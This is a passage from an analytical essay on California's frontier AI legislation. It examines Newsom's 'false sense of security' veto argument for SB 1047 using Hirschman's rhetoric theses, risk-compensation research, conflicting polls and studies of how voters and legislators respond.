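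A partial law could make a better one less likely. SB 1047 took a year of political fighting, and after such a fight legislators might not want to return to AI. A promise to extend a law to smaller models later is also weak if nobody collects the information that would show when to do it. SB 53 has this problem because it encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold. However, the dozen or more other bills Newsom signed show that legislators can pass several AI laws in one session, and nobody has shown that passing a frontier law makes them less willing to pass others.

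### Hirschman's three arguments against reform

The claim that a safety law makes people less safe belongs to an old family of arguments. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to political and social reforms, including the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. He found that opponents repeatedly made three claims. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing important. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable society already has.

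The perversity, futility and jeopardy theses all appeared after the veto. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security is a mild form of the perversity thesis, since it implies that a safety law could leave people less protected. The phrase "without making anyone safer" in the DeepLearning.AI letter expresses the futility thesis. The California Chamber of Commerce used the jeopardy thesis when it thanked Newsom, warning that the bill would have put the state's position as the global centre of innovation "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). It did not complain that the bill left out small models.

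Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments don't fit together well. If a reform changes nothing, it can't also make matters worse. A critic of SB 1047 who makes both claims has to explain how a law too weak to affect AI companies could still strongly affect what the public believes. That is possible, because a symbolic law can attract a lot of publicity, but the critic needs evidence for it.

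An argument isn't wrong just because it fits one of Hirschman's patterns. Hirschman accepted that some reforms do backfire. He also described similar patterns in reformers' arguments, including the claim that disaster is close and only immediate action will prevent it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, warned after the veto that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Anyone who rejects Newsom's argument only because it fits a pattern would have to reject Calvin's for the same reason.

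Every law leaves something out, so an opponent can accuse any safety law of giving a false sense of security. The same objection applies to Newsom's preferred approach. If California regulated AI only in hospitals, banks and other high-risk settings, people might wrongly think they were safe from a criminal who runs a model at home. The objection therefore counts against a particular law only if there is evidence that the law would create an unusually large false sense of security.

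### Headlines with and without warnings

The best experimental support for the psychological part of the argument comes from research on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) tested what happens when fact-checkers put warnings on only some false headlines. Readers might take a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline and found it true.

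In the first experiment, 5,271 people recruited online judged whether headlines were accurate. Warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them. But people who saw warnings also rated the unmarked headlines as slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. The experiment also included a group that saw labels confirming some of the true headlines. The table shows how often people would consider sharing the false ones.

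| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | None shown | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus confirmation of some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Partial warnings therefore reduced sharing by 13.7 percentage points where they appeared and increased it by 6.4 points where they did not. If those two effects stayed the same whatever the coverage, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines once they covered more than about 32 percent of them:

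6.4 ÷ (13.7 + 6.4) = 0.32

Below that level, they would do more harm than good. The false-sense-of-security argument needs this kind of evidence, which measures both the benefit where the protection applies and the harm where it doesn't.

The two effects probably would not stay the same, however. Pennycook and colleagues give a mathematical model in which trusting unmarked headlines more can be a reasonable inference. In a simplified version, half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers mark a share t of the false ones. The chance that an unmarked headline is true is then:

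1 ÷ (2 − t)

If fact-checkers mark half of the false headlines, the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. If they mark only a tenth, it rises to about 53 percent. A reader who knows that fact-checkers examine few headlines should therefore learn almost nothing from a missing warning.

This finding applies only partly to AI law. The participants saw marked and unmarked headlines together, just before judging them. A person who opens an app built on a small model sees no sign of SB 53 and no list of models that passed or failed a test. To assume mistakenly that an official had checked the app, that person would have to know that California has an AI safety law but not that it exempts small models.

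The effect could become much stronger if governments issued visible safety labels for AI products. In the experiment, the extra trust in unmarked headlines disappeared when some true headlines were marked as confirmed, because people could then tell that an unmarked headline might not have been checked. An AI regulator could apply the same remedy by publishing which models it has tested and stating plainly that it has not examined the rest. That would be much cheaper than testing every small model, and it would address the false belief without removing the law.

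### Masks, helmets and risk compensation

A false belief does harm only if people act on it. Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risks when they have some protection. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment in cars by driving less carefully, and that this cancelled most or all of the benefit.

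During the Covid-19 pandemic, some officials similarly worried that people wearing masks would wash their hands less or stand closer together. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*. They found six community experiments on masks, covering more than 2,000 households, that had also measured hand hygiene. People in the mask groups did not wash or disinfect their hands less often than the others, and in two experiments they reported washing them more. Observational studies also suggested that other people kept further away from someone in a mask.

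The article is an overview of existing research and doesn't combine the results into a single effect size. None of the six experiments was designed to measure risk compensation, so they might have missed a small effect. Even so, they show no sign of an effect large enough to cancel the benefits of masks.

Research on bicycle helmets supports a similar conclusion. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. This count doesn't measure the average size of the effect.

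These findings don't transfer neatly to AI law either, because a mask or helmet protects the person who chooses to wear it and can feel it, while a law regulates companies most people never deal with. In *Risky Business* (2000), the traffic-safety researcher James Hedlund identified four conditions that make risk compensation more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it. A frontier law is hard to notice and has little direct effect on most people's lives. If cyclists seldom compensate for wearing a helmet, most people probably won't compensate much for a law they have barely heard of.

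Professional buyers may be an exception. A hospital manager who chooses software has reason to know that AI laws exist and is often free to save time by skipping a check. If the manager assumed that any model on sale must have passed a government test, a frontier law could lead the hospital to use an unsafe small model. None of these studies tested such buyers, and a finding about ordinary cyclists is weak evidence of how they would behave.

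The research therefore supports a limited version of Newsom's claim. People can draw false conclusions from partial protection, especially when they see protected and unprotected things together. There is much less evidence that they then become so careless that the protection does more harm than good. None of the research is about AI law, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

### What changed after the veto

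Newsom's phrase spread quickly. The Decoder used it in the headline *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives "false sense of security"*, changing "could give" to "gives". KQED and Understanding AI also quoted it. These articles show that the phrase influenced how journalists described the veto, but not that readers accepted it.

Enthusiasm for compute thresholds was already declining before the veto. Transformer wrote in October 2024 that thresholds had seemed "on top of the world" the previous November but had since been falling out of favour. It described Newsom as following the lead of certain academics. Researchers had already published the main criticisms, including Hooker's essay, so he more likely amplified the doubts than started them.

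The veto had clearer consequences for California law. It stopped SB 1047, and on the same day Newsom announced a group of experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to help develop new safeguards. His veto message may have persuaded some people that thresholds based on size were a mistake, but the Legislature later passed SB 53 with SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, and Newsom signed it.

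Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who supported SB 1047, thought opponents would regret rejecting a narrow bill because California's next attempt would be much worse. Another supporter, thezvi, expected SB 1047 to be the lightest bill the industry would ever get, and feared that a long list of rules on particular uses would replace it. But SB 53 was lighter than SB 1047 and did not require outside audits. States have passed many laws on particular uses of AI, but they were already doing so before the veto, as Newsom's dozen bills show.

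*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's open letter from July 2026, contains an argument similar to Newsom's that a rule for large models would leave the danger from small ones. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control the models after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", since closed models can also fail or be hacked. They conclude that open models should not be banned, because a ban would leave the danger from closed ones.

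According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026), 25 companies and organisations signed the letter at first, and another 52, including OpenAI, soon joined them. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August. This number shows how much of the industry opposed new limits, but it is weak evidence about safety, given the signatories' commercial interests.

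Nothing documented connects the letter to the veto, and reports at the time give more immediate causes for the letter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) mentions the attack on Hugging Face, a proposed law to require a "kill switch" for AI models, and possible sanctions on Chinese developers. LeMagIT reads the letter as an indirect answer to Ball, by then at OpenAI, who had argued a week earlier that government agencies could discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models by creating legal uncertainty. Willison links it to the government's action against Fable 5. The letter resembles Newsom's earlier argument, but that may only be because opponents of any partial rule can easily use the same argument.

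By late 2026, a prominent complaint about compute thresholds was that they would cover too many companies, nearly the opposite of Newsom's objection. In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the criticism on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he estimated the leading models take about 100 times the threshold's compute and worried that the costs would give richer laboratories an advantage over smaller developers.

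## How the public and policymakers respond

When Newsom warned of a false sense of security, he was predicting what the public would believe. In the twelve weeks before the veto, pollsters questioned several thousand Californians about SB 1047, and their results ranged from strong support to clear opposition. Most research on legislators measures whether they pay attention to AI, not how they vote.

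### Polls with opposite results

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, polled Californians in July and again in early August. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains all 15 questions from July, and its *Poll* gives the August results. A few days later, the firm Bold Decision ran a survey that the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of SB 1047, later promoted. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) describes the findings.

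In September, AIPI agreed on the wording of another poll with Dean Ball, the policy writer who opposed the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The morning after the veto, *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) presented a poll by the University of Southern California (USC) and two other universities.

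| Poll | Interviews | Sample | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% | +37 |
| USC and partners | Published 30 September | 1,685 likely voters | 57% | 15% | +42 |

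The Chamber's interviews began four days after AIPI's August interviews ended, yet the margins differ by 58 points. Based on the pollsters' margins of error, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points. Public opinion is also unlikely to have reversed in four days.

Respondents had heard very different accounts of the bill. Rosenblatt's respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to decide how companies can develop AI models, and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people expected companies to leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill and no mention of danger from AI.

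The sentence about start-ups was misleading. The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if the computing cost more than $100 million, and it capped fines at a share of that cost. A start-up could therefore be fined tens of millions of dollars, but only if it had spent that much on computing for one model, and only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question used language from the bill. Wiener called the survey a "push poll", meaning a poll designed to influence people more than to measure their opinions.

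AIPI's July question described safety tests, and liability for developers who cause catastrophic harm without taking precautions. It then gave arguments from both sides. The joint poll with Ball listed the bill's audits, its new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue, and put the opponents' argument first.

| Poll | What people read about small developers | What people read about dangers |
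|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Opponents worry that small and open-source developers will suffer most | Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Chamber of Commerce | Small start-ups could pay tens of millions in fines, stated as a fact | Nothing |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | Opponents expect harm to open-source AI | Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons |

Groups that backed the bill reported even higher support. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor, commissioned a national poll of 1,136 registered voters. Its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), reported that 80 percent wanted Newsom to sign. The question, published in the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), referred to tests for the "most powerful AI systems" and to AI that could shut down the power grid or disrupt the financial system.

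The USC poll is useful because the universities had no declared position on the bill, and its margin is close to AIPI's. Korte and Gardiner's article doesn't include the poll's wording, so readers can't judge from it whether the wording was neutral. But together with the joint poll, the USC poll suggests that most Californians with an opinion liked the general idea of the bill.

### Why the polls are not an experiment

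The 58-point gap between the 2024 polls may not be due only to the one sentence about start-ups, because the polls also used different samples, dates and introductory questions. The Chamber's respondents could answer "neutral", while AIPI's could answer "not sure". The bill also changed during August, when legislators amended it to meet some of Anthropic's objections. To measure the effect of the sentence, a pollster would have to take a single sample, decide at random which description each person reads, and keep everything else the same.

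Answers varied even within a single poll. In AIPI's July poll, 59 percent of respondents supported the bill, 52 percent thought Newsom should sign it, and 47 percent thought their representatives should vote for it. The share who were not sure rose from 22 to 34 to 38 percent across the three questions. Since the same people answered all three on the same day, many of them probably had no settled opinion.

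The joint poll shows something similar. The bill led by 37 points on the main question and by 26 after people had read more of each side's arguments. The lead dropped to 15 points when the pollsters named well-known supporters and opponents and mentioned the burden on start-ups. Some of that drop may reflect concern for start-ups, and some may reflect people siding with Nancy Pelosi or against Elon Musk. The pollsters introduced both at once, so the poll can't separate their effects.

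### What pollsters did not ask

Newsom objected that smaller models might be as dangerous as larger ones. These pollsters did not report testing any argument that makes that claim. The interviews also took place before the public had read his veto message, so the results can't show how people reacted to it.

When the pollsters did mention smallness, they meant small companies. Worry about small companies is a reason to narrow the law, which is nearly the opposite of Newsom's point, since worry about small models is a reason to widen it or write a different one.

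Another of AIPI's July questions comes closest to testing demand for a wider law. Twenty-five percent of respondents thought the bill was "not aggressive enough", 14 percent thought it too aggressive, and 60 percent thought it about right. However, "aggressive" could refer to the size of the fines as easily as to the range of models covered.

AIPI also varied its terms between questions. Support was 74 percent for safety measures for "advanced" models, 73 percent for various protections for "high-risk" models, 70 percent for liability for developers of "large" models, and 67 percent for tests of large models. Each question described a different duty, so these small differences are little evidence of which models people want to regulate, and many respondents may simply have favoured safety.

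The false-sense-of-security argument rests in part on the premise that people had noticed SB 1047, but neither the Chamber, in its five questions, nor AIPI, in its 15 in July, asked whether people had already heard of the bill. Rosenblatt reports that 87 percent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but AI is a much broader subject than the bill.

### What Californians worry about

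In the summer of 2025, after the veto and before SB 53 was signed, a broader survey asked 1,601 adults which risks worried them most (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025, *Carnegie California AI Survey*). Respondents could pick several.

| Risk | Share worried |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 72% |
| Spam or fraud | 65% |
| Misinformation and manipulation | 64% |
| Cybersecurity | 61% |
| Deepfakes and other false content | 58% |
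| Loss of human control over AI | 56% |
| Harmful content, including intimate images without consent | 53% |
| Chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 38% |

Respondents chose fraud far more often than weapons. Small models can already help with fraud and fake images, while weapons are one of the main dangers that frontier laws address. Loss of control is an exception, since more than half of respondents chose it even though it is mainly a fear about advanced systems. Klaus and colleagues warn that fewer people may have chosen weapons because they knew less about that danger, rather than because they judged it less serious.

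In the same survey by Klaus and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents agreed that the government should make companies run safety tests on their "most advanced systems" and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. Californians worry most about harms that don't require a frontier model, but they also strongly support testing frontier models. These views are compatible because someone can want protection from both fraud and disasters.

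The 77 percent does not mean that Californians want rules only for the most advanced systems. Respondents could only agree or disagree with one statement, and people often agree with a rule that sounds reasonable. A poll about scope would have to offer a choice, such as testing every AI model, testing only the most powerful, or regulating only dangerous uses. It would also need to mention the cost, because testing every model sounds more attractive when no cost is mentioned.

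The survey could still help test Newsom's prediction, because California had no frontier safety law when Klaus and colleagues carried it out. If researchers repeated it now and found that worry about fraud had fallen mainly among people who had heard of SB 53, that would be some evidence of false reassurance, though not conclusive evidence, because people who follow news about AI laws differ from those who don't.

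### Headlines about human extinction

Critics of the focus on frontier models often claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from harm that AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

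Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do, how likely each outcome was, and how much it would matter.

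The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings. The last column uses the researchers' correction for the large number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
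| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously, raising ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7 percent of its range. Concern about immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose.

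The only result that points towards distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, and narrowly missing the usual cutoff of 0.05 is not reason enough to ignore it. But the larger June experiment found no fall. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass an uncorrected 5 percent test by chance, so replication matters more here than any single result.

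People also remained more worried about immediate harm than about catastrophe. In June, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm and thought such harm was more likely. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that public debate doesn't have to be "either-or".

The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read five headlines, so they can't show what years of news coverage do. Worrying about one AI risk apparently doesn't make people worry less about another, but legislators' time is limited. The experiments can't show whether a legislature that spends months on a frontier bill has less time for one on fake images.

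They also tested reactions to news of a danger, while Newsom was concerned about reactions to news of protection. Reading that AI might destroy humanity may make someone more suspicious of AI in general, whereas reading that California has passed an AI safety law might make them relax. The finding that warnings about large systems don't reduce worry about other harms is therefore only indirect evidence about what a law would do.

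### Messages about jobs and children

Campaigners want to know what motivates people to act on AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations that want more public pressure for regulation, so they were looking for effective messages, not a balanced account of the risks.

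The weak response to existential risk has three possible explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test did not isolate these causes, so they remain suggestions from earlier psychological research.

The connection with daily life matters for the dispute about small models because a parent can much more easily imagine a classmate making a fake nude picture of their child than a frontier model helping someone build a weapon. If campaigners follow the advice to connect AI risks with daily life, public pressure may favour rules on uses and products over compute thresholds. The many state laws on companion chatbots fit that expectation, though legislators also had other reasons to pass them.

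Trippenbach and colleagues also found that few people think about AI policy. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, even after leading scientists warned of human extinction, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI chatbots. This low interest is another reason to doubt that most people notice AI laws.

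### How to test the warning itself

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested the claim that a law for large models gives a false sense of security. They didn't compare messages about frontier models with messages about small ones either. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups and give each a different text:

- an article unrelated to AI;
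- a report that a new law requires safety tests for the most powerful AI models;
- the same report, with a sentence explaining that the law doesn't cover smaller models;
- the report and the explanation, followed by Newsom's warning.

Participants would then say how safe they felt from AI fraud, whether they would check the identity of a relative who phoned to ask for money, and whether they supported the law or a wider one. If the plain report made people feel safer from fraud than the unrelated article did, Newsom would have been right about how people react. If the explanatory sentence removed that effect, a government could avoid it by describing its law accurately.

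The fourth text would show how the warning affects readers. The warning might increase support for a wider law, as Newsom's critics thought it logically should, or it might reduce support for the existing law without building support for an alternative. It could do both in different people, so the researchers would have to ask about each law separately.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

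n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who support the law, and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 15.7 comes from the usual standards for such studies, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With 60 percent support and a difference of 5 percentage points, each group needs about 1,500 people, or 6,000 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly twice that number across their three experiments.

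*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after the event. This design is cheap, but without a comparison group it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of answering the same questions twice. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk also differ from most voters.

### Emails to state legislators

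*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) points out that there is less research on politicians than on voters. The largest experiment on legislators and AI dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For that experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them.

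Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. The email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or just introduced the think tank, and each type had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories. One was about competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom the police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

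Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent, both in relative terms. If 5 percent of offices had engaged with the introduction (an invented figure), 6.4 percent would have engaged with the expert information and 6.7 percent with a story. With about 2,430 offices in each group, that would be 122, 156 and 163 offices. Stories and expert information differ by only seven offices in this example, which illustrates why Schiff and Schiff treat them as equally effective.

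Emails about ethics attracted as much attention as emails about economic competition, among both Democrats and Republicans. Offices responded more in states with well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed AI laws. The emails were randomly assigned to thousands of offices, so this is strong evidence about what gets a response.

The results are much weaker evidence about the dispute over small models, because none of the emails compared such models with frontier systems. Still, the Williams story involved a specialised system used by the police, and the results suggest that campaigners don't need a story about the end of the world to interest a legislator, since a single vivid case may be enough.

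### What legislators say and what they pass

The same researchers later surveyed legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, just under 2 percent. Of these, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two views of AI's social and ethical risks, 73 percent said the risks were a major concern rather than easy to deal with.

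Democratic legislators were more likely than Republicans to choose formal government regulation (67 percent versus 38 percent), and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so even with a perfectly random sample the Democratic figure could be wrong by about 15 points. Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because legislators who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in AI than the 98 percent who ignored it.

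Jacobson and colleagues also studied how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. These laws covered facial recognition, hiring, insurance prices and risk scores for bail decisions, and none depended on model size. State legislators were regulating specialised systems years before they took up frontier models with SB 1047.

A version of the false-sense-of-security argument came up in Illinois. In 2019, the state began to require employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notice alone might fail to prevent racial discrimination while giving employers cover for using the technology. This concern seems more plausible than Newsom's worry that a weak law would reassure the public, since an employer knows about the law and can point to it when someone complains.

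The narrow law didn't prevent Illinois from passing a wider one two years later. Employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview must now report the race and ethnicity of the people they interview and hire. The change was more controversial than the first law, which had passed with support from both parties. Some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses, and a small group of Republicans voted against the change.

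One state is little evidence. Jacobson and colleagues also picked their cases from AI regulations that had passed, so they would have missed any state where everyone was satisfied with a weak first law and dropped the subject. Finding out how often legislators extend narrow laws would require following many such laws over several years.

### Clicks, opinions and votes

Schiff and Schiff measured attention, which can lead to a vote either way. An email program may record a message as opened when a legislator's assistant has only glanced at it and deleted it. A click shows slightly more interest, and attending a webinar takes an hour, but a legislator may attend because she opposes regulation and wants to know what the other side is planning.

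A legislator risks nothing by giving her opinion in an anonymous survey, but voting for a bill can lose her donors, allies or the goodwill of party leaders. She also has to accept or reject the whole text, so a legislator who thinks small models are dangerous might vote for a bill on frontier models because it is a start, or against it because it leaves small models out.

The reasons politicians give in public are also evidence of which arguments they expect to sound acceptable. These may be their real reasons, but a politician who decides under pressure from a donor has a strong incentive to give a more acceptable one.

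Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, came closer to measuring decisions by giving state legislators research on pending bills, choosing at random who received what. As he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he met about 75 legislators in a southern state, prepared briefings on 16 real bills, and briefed each legislator on four of them. He could then compare the positions of legislators he had briefed on a bill with those of colleagues he hadn't. A researcher could use the same method for small models, briefing some legislators on them before a vote on a bill on frontier models and seeing whether they asked for amendments, voted no or did nothing different.

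Campaigners' own figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because they are self-reported and measure effort. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters of the bill, more than 4,000 people called Governor Newsom's office in September 2024 to ask him to sign it, and more than 7,000 signed a petition. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, though without the calls he might have been less regretful or his message less conciliatory.

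Public opinion may have limited influence on AI policy. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) finds that only public discussion of AI's economic side affects how much attention policymakers give it, and that discussion of its ethics had no such effect. That would make a poll about jobs more useful to a campaigner than one about safety, and it fits the Chamber's decision to build its question around investment and start-ups.

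### What one veto can show

The Legislature backed SB 1047 by wide margins. An earlier version passed the Senate 32 to 1, and the first count in the Assembly was 41 to 9, according to The American Prospect. Wiener told Korte and Gardiner that he first heard the governor's criticisms on the day of the veto. If so, the Legislature had no chance to respond to them, and its votes don't show what members thought of the objection about smaller models.

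Newsom's decision shows that broad support in the polls was not enough to get a frontier bill signed. It also shows that a governor considered the false-sense-of-security argument respectable enough to use publicly. It doesn't show that the argument persuaded him, because several other influences also favored a veto. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto the bill, and Pelosi had publicly opposed it. The investment firms a16z and Y Combinator had hired lobbyists with ties to him. Korte and Gardiner add that he often sets up expert groups to soften unpopular vetoes, as he did here.

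There is also no comparable decision to set this one against. Newsom signed or vetoed hundreds of bills that weekend, and he rejected other safety measures unrelated to AI, including health warnings on gas stoves and a speeding alarm for new cars. It is impossible to know what he would have done in September 2024 with a bill that covered small models, even if the lobbying had been the same. A broader bill might have met his stated objection, or it might have brought thousands more developers into the campaign against it.
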